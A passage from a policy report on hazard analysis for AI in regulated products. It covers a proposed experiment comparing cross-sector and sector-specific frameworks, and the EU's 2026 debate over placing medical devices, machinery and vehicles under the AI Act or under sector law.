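They suggest replacing the web search with a sector's own records, such as medical-device incident reports or car safety standards, but they have not reported a test of this. Using these records could help considerably with finding knowledge already in print. A journal article reported the gap in medical spending between Black and white Americans 22 years before the study of Optum's software, and a good search on "cost as a measure of need" might have found it. But no search could have found what German train drivers think about an empty pram on the track before somebody interviewed them, because their views had not been recorded.

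Current models can therefore probably supply part of the missing sector knowledge by suggesting extra hazards after a team has made its own list. The evidence for letting them rate hazards or rule any out is much weaker.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A proper test would give many independent teams the same learned system shortly before its release, with the same documents and the same number of hours. The organisers would randomly assign each team to use either a cross-sector framework or the sector's standard. They would also put someone who knows the sector on half the teams in each group. Otherwise, a good result for the sector standard might only reflect the sector knowledge of the people who usually use it.

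Reviewers would rewrite all the lists in one format so that the scorers couldn't tell which text a team had used. After some years, the scorers would compare each list with the incidents that had occurred and count a hazard only if an engineer could have acted on the entry. They would also report the length of each list, since a very long one will include some of the right hazards by luck.

The test needs about 80 teams, which is manageable. Suppose 40% of teams with the general framework find a particular hazard, compared with 70% of teams with the sector standard. The organisers need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They can use the same 80 teams to measure the effect of the sector expert, since half of the teams have one. With three people per team working 12 hours each, the analyses would take 2,880 hours,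 less than two years of one person's working time.

Waiting for incidents to confirm the findings is harder. If a team finds a hazard that could kill someone, the organisers have to tell the manufacturer, who may then fix it before it causes an incident. The scorers should therefore also count hazards that the manufacturer can reproduce in a test.

A quicker version would use a system already in service whose maker holds unpublished fault and complaint records. The teams would work without those records, which the scorers could open the next day. Language models could take part on the same terms if their training data included nothing about the incidents. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tried something similar on a small scale in hospitals in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. They had two teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the findings with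 incident reports from the hospitals' own trust.

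## The European Union's choice between cross-sector and sector rules

Nobody had run an experiment of this kind by the first half of 2026, when the European Union debated whether the AI Act or each industry's own law should govern AI in regulated products. The debate concerned Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws in two sections.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk under the Act if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices meet both conditions, though some simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not.

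Manufacturers of products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, on top of those in the product law. The Act's requirements include risk management under Article 9, data governance and human oversight. Section A originally listed 12 laws, on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices.

Hardly any of the Act applies directly to manufacturers of products in Section B. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under the product law. Cars and trains have been in Section B from the start. The Act's full title, which appears at the top of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the vehicle and rail laws that the Act amends for this purpose. A robotaxi company or the maker of an obstacle detector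 for trains would therefore have no duties under Article 9, so the grades for Article 9 in those cases are hypothetical.

The split between Sections A and B broadly follows how the EU regulates each product, not how well its hazards are understood. Laws in Section A set general safety goals and leave the details to harmonised standards, while those in Section B rely more on detailed technical rules and approval by public authorities. Medical devices are in Section A because of how they are regulated, although their makers have analysed hazards for about as long as carmakers have.

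### The compromise of May 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. In March 2026 the European Parliament went further and proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B, while the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to move only the machinery law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Negotiations failed on 28 April but led to an agreement on the night of 6 to 7 May, largely on the Council's terms.

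The result is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July. It creates three different arrangements for the industries that matter here:

| Product | Section | How the AI requirements reach the manufacturer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A | Directly from the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | B since July 2026 | The Commission must write them into machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
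| Cars and trains | B from the start | The Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain rules | None set |

The date for medical devices is a year later than before. MedTech Europe (2026), the European trade association of device makers, describes the delay as two years, counting from the Act's general starting date.

The move changes less for machinery than it seems to. A powered garage door is a machine in EU law, so its maker will find the requirements for a high-risk person-detector in machinery law rather than in the AI Act. But the Commission must ensure that machinery law reflects the Act's requirements, including those on risk management. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers can also use the AI Act's harmonised standards. If prEN 18228 becomes a harmonised standard under the Act, the door's engineers could follow the same cross-sector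 procedure as before.

For products still in Section A, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the product law gives equivalent or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament or the Council can block these acts within three months, a period they can extend to six. If the Commission waits until the last day, manufacturers will have only six to nine months between learning the final rules and having to follow them.

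Article 9 is one of the requirements the Commission can limit, so it will have to judge whether hazard analysis under device law is equivalent. That depends on which harms it compares. The condition covers protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", so on a literal reading, equal protection of health alone might be enough. A second condition, that the overall level of protection must not fall, should prevent this. ISO 14971 works as well as prEN 18228 for a late sepsis alert, but it doesn't count unequal treatment of patients as a harm in itself. The sensible solution is to let device makers use their existing procedure for injuries and keep the Act's duty to look for violations of rights.

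Many devices will be temporarily exempt from the requirements. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which matters a great deal for products whose behaviour comes from data.

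### The manufacturers' case

The device makers' best argument is that specialists in medical devices would check the product. Under device law, most AI devices already need review by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament's plan would have kept the safeguards on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging. Notified bodies that specialise in medical devices would have checked these safeguards as part of their usual assessment. An assessor who knows how a ward works is more likely than one who knows only machine learning to notice that a doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection.

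BVMed, the German device makers' association, adds that device law already provides for strict safety requirements, harmonised standards, market surveillance and incident reporting. In its March position paper, *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), it also objected that the authorities, notified bodies and standards needed for the AI Act were not ready. That was true, and prEN 18228 is still a draft, but the objection was an argument for giving manufacturers more time, which they got.

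The evidence that duplication is expensive is weaker. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), moving machinery saves a typical small or medium-sized company "up to €600,000" in duplicated costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include 120 large corporations. It bases the figure on a 2025 report published by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. All three have an interest in lighter regulation.

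The figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so companies would normally spend less. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't separate the cost of duplicated work from the cost of meeting the AI requirements once. Machinery makers will still have to meet those requirements through machinery law, so the move can save them only the cost of the duplicated work.

DIGITALEUROPE also mentions a projection that the AI Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The figure comes from a July 2021 study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published three years before the Act became law. The study covered the whole Act, so it can't isolate the cost of the overlap with device law.

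Even an accurate cost figure wouldn't settle the matter without an estimate of the benefit. Suppose the overlap costs each company €600,000, and a government is willing to spend €3 million to prevent one death. The second set of rules would then be worth its cost if it prevented one death for every five companies. Nobody in the dispute seems to have estimated how many deaths the second set would prevent.

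The AI Act already lets manufacturers avoid some of the duplication. They can add AI risks to their existing risk management and quality systems, and the assessment under the product law can also cover the AI requirements, so DIGITALEUROPE's phrase "double conformity assessment" is somewhat misleading. Still, a manufacturer has to follow two sets of requirements even if it keeps one file, and its notified body needs a second approval. Notified bodies for devices can check the AI requirements without that approval until January 2028, but the requirements don't apply until August 2028. If too few of them get the approval in time, new devices will have to wait.

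Waiting can also hurt patients. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of EU device law found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. This is better evidence than the investment forecast, but the problems arose under the same device rules that the manufacturers would like to rely on, before the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied to anyone.

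### The assessors' case

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. In its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices alongside the reform of device law. On 3 December it added that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks can create new risks for patients.

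TÜV-Verband's members earn money from independent checks. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists patient safety among the association's aims, along with preserving the system of notified bodies and periodic recertification. Its interest in this question is less obvious, because some TÜV companies are notified bodies for medical devices and would also check the AI requirements under MedTech Europe's preferred arrangement. They would lose work mainly if the requirements became weaker or checks became rarer.

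The health-cost software shows why those requirements might matter. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to consider discrimination as a separate risk, but ISO 14971 does not. The 2026 guide to ISO 14971 also does not cover generative AI.

However, Article 9 is no better than ISO 14971 at leading an analyst to most of the clinical hazards described earlier. For the sepsis model's dependence on doctors' suspicion, both were rated "contained", while the new medical guide was rated "prompted". A European manufacturer of such a model would therefore gain more from using that guide than from being in one section of Annex I rather than the other.

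### The revision of the medical-device regulations

The manufacturers lost in May, but the question is open again in a separate proposed law. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the two EU regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests such as blood tests. The proposal would also change the AI Act's list of product laws, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025). Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become the main framework and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent.

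The proposal would achieve for devices what Parliament failed to get for all products. It would affect an industry of more than 38,000 companies, according to the European Commission (2025), although only some of them make AI devices.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. Its version keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree before the revision can become law, and in May it insisted on keeping devices under both sets of rules.

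If devices move, the most important detail will be how the AI requirements get into device law. For machinery, the Commission must write them in by a deadline. For cars and trains, it only has to take them into account when it next adopts certain rules, which could be years away. Devices should get at least the machinery arrangement, because otherwise manufacturers might have no binding requirements on bias or data quality for a long time after August 2028.

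Moving medical devices out of Section A would also waste any work the Commission does on delegated acts for them by August 2027, because its power to limit overlaps applies only to products in that section.

### Who is supposed to find which hazards

According to the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, the Act covers risks "inherent to AI systems", namely bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. Product law covers the remaining risks, so the two complement each other without duplication.

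This division works for some hazards. A loose compression plate on a mammography machine belongs to device law, and a shortage of training images of women with dense breast tissue belongs to the AI Act. But identifying many of the hazards in the documented cases required knowledge of both AI and the product. In the Cruise crash, for example, a weakness in perception became dangerous because of a decision about driving. An AI specialist with a list of five AI risks and a vehicle engineer with a list of malfunctions could each do their job properly and still miss that combination.

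The Act's provision for combined risk management helps because it allows a single team to consider both AI risks and device risks. It doesn't require a single team, though, and a manufacturer could just as easily have AI specialists write one chapter and device engineers another.

Section B has a possible advantage that neither side emphasized. Someone who knows the industry could turn the general requirements into specific ones once, for every manufacturer. For example, "robustness" could become a requirement to test whether a vehicle detects people lying beside it. But the Commission could also copy the AI Act's general wording into the sector law almost unchanged, which would help engineers no more than the Act itself does. The duty to make machinery law reflect the Act somewhat encourages this copying.

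The new definition of "safety component" has a similar weakness. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Components that only provide convenience or efficiency are generally excluded unless their failure would be dangerous. The manufacturer therefore has to know what could go wrong before it can classify a component, but the hazard analysis is meant to find that out. For example, most engineers would have seen the mislabelled map in the Cruise crash as a convenience. Cars are in Section B, where the same definition determines which AI components the Commission's rules must cover. A hospital robot with a similar map could present the same problem.

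### The missing incident evidence

None of the regulation's 47 recitals mentions an accident involving a machine or a medical device. The reasons they give for the changes are late standards, the burden on companies and the "specific nature" of machinery. DIGITALEUROPE and MedTech Europe cited no incidents in their responses to the May agreement either. The TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions can create new risks for patients, but its warning did not report existing injuries.

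Both sides could have used American incident records. The manufacturers could have pointed out that most of the 266 adverse events in the Macquarie study were the kind of equipment failure that device law has covered for decades. Their opponents could have replied that adverse-event reports rarely reveal bias or missed diagnoses. European evidence would have been harder to find, because most regulators' databases don't record which devices use AI.
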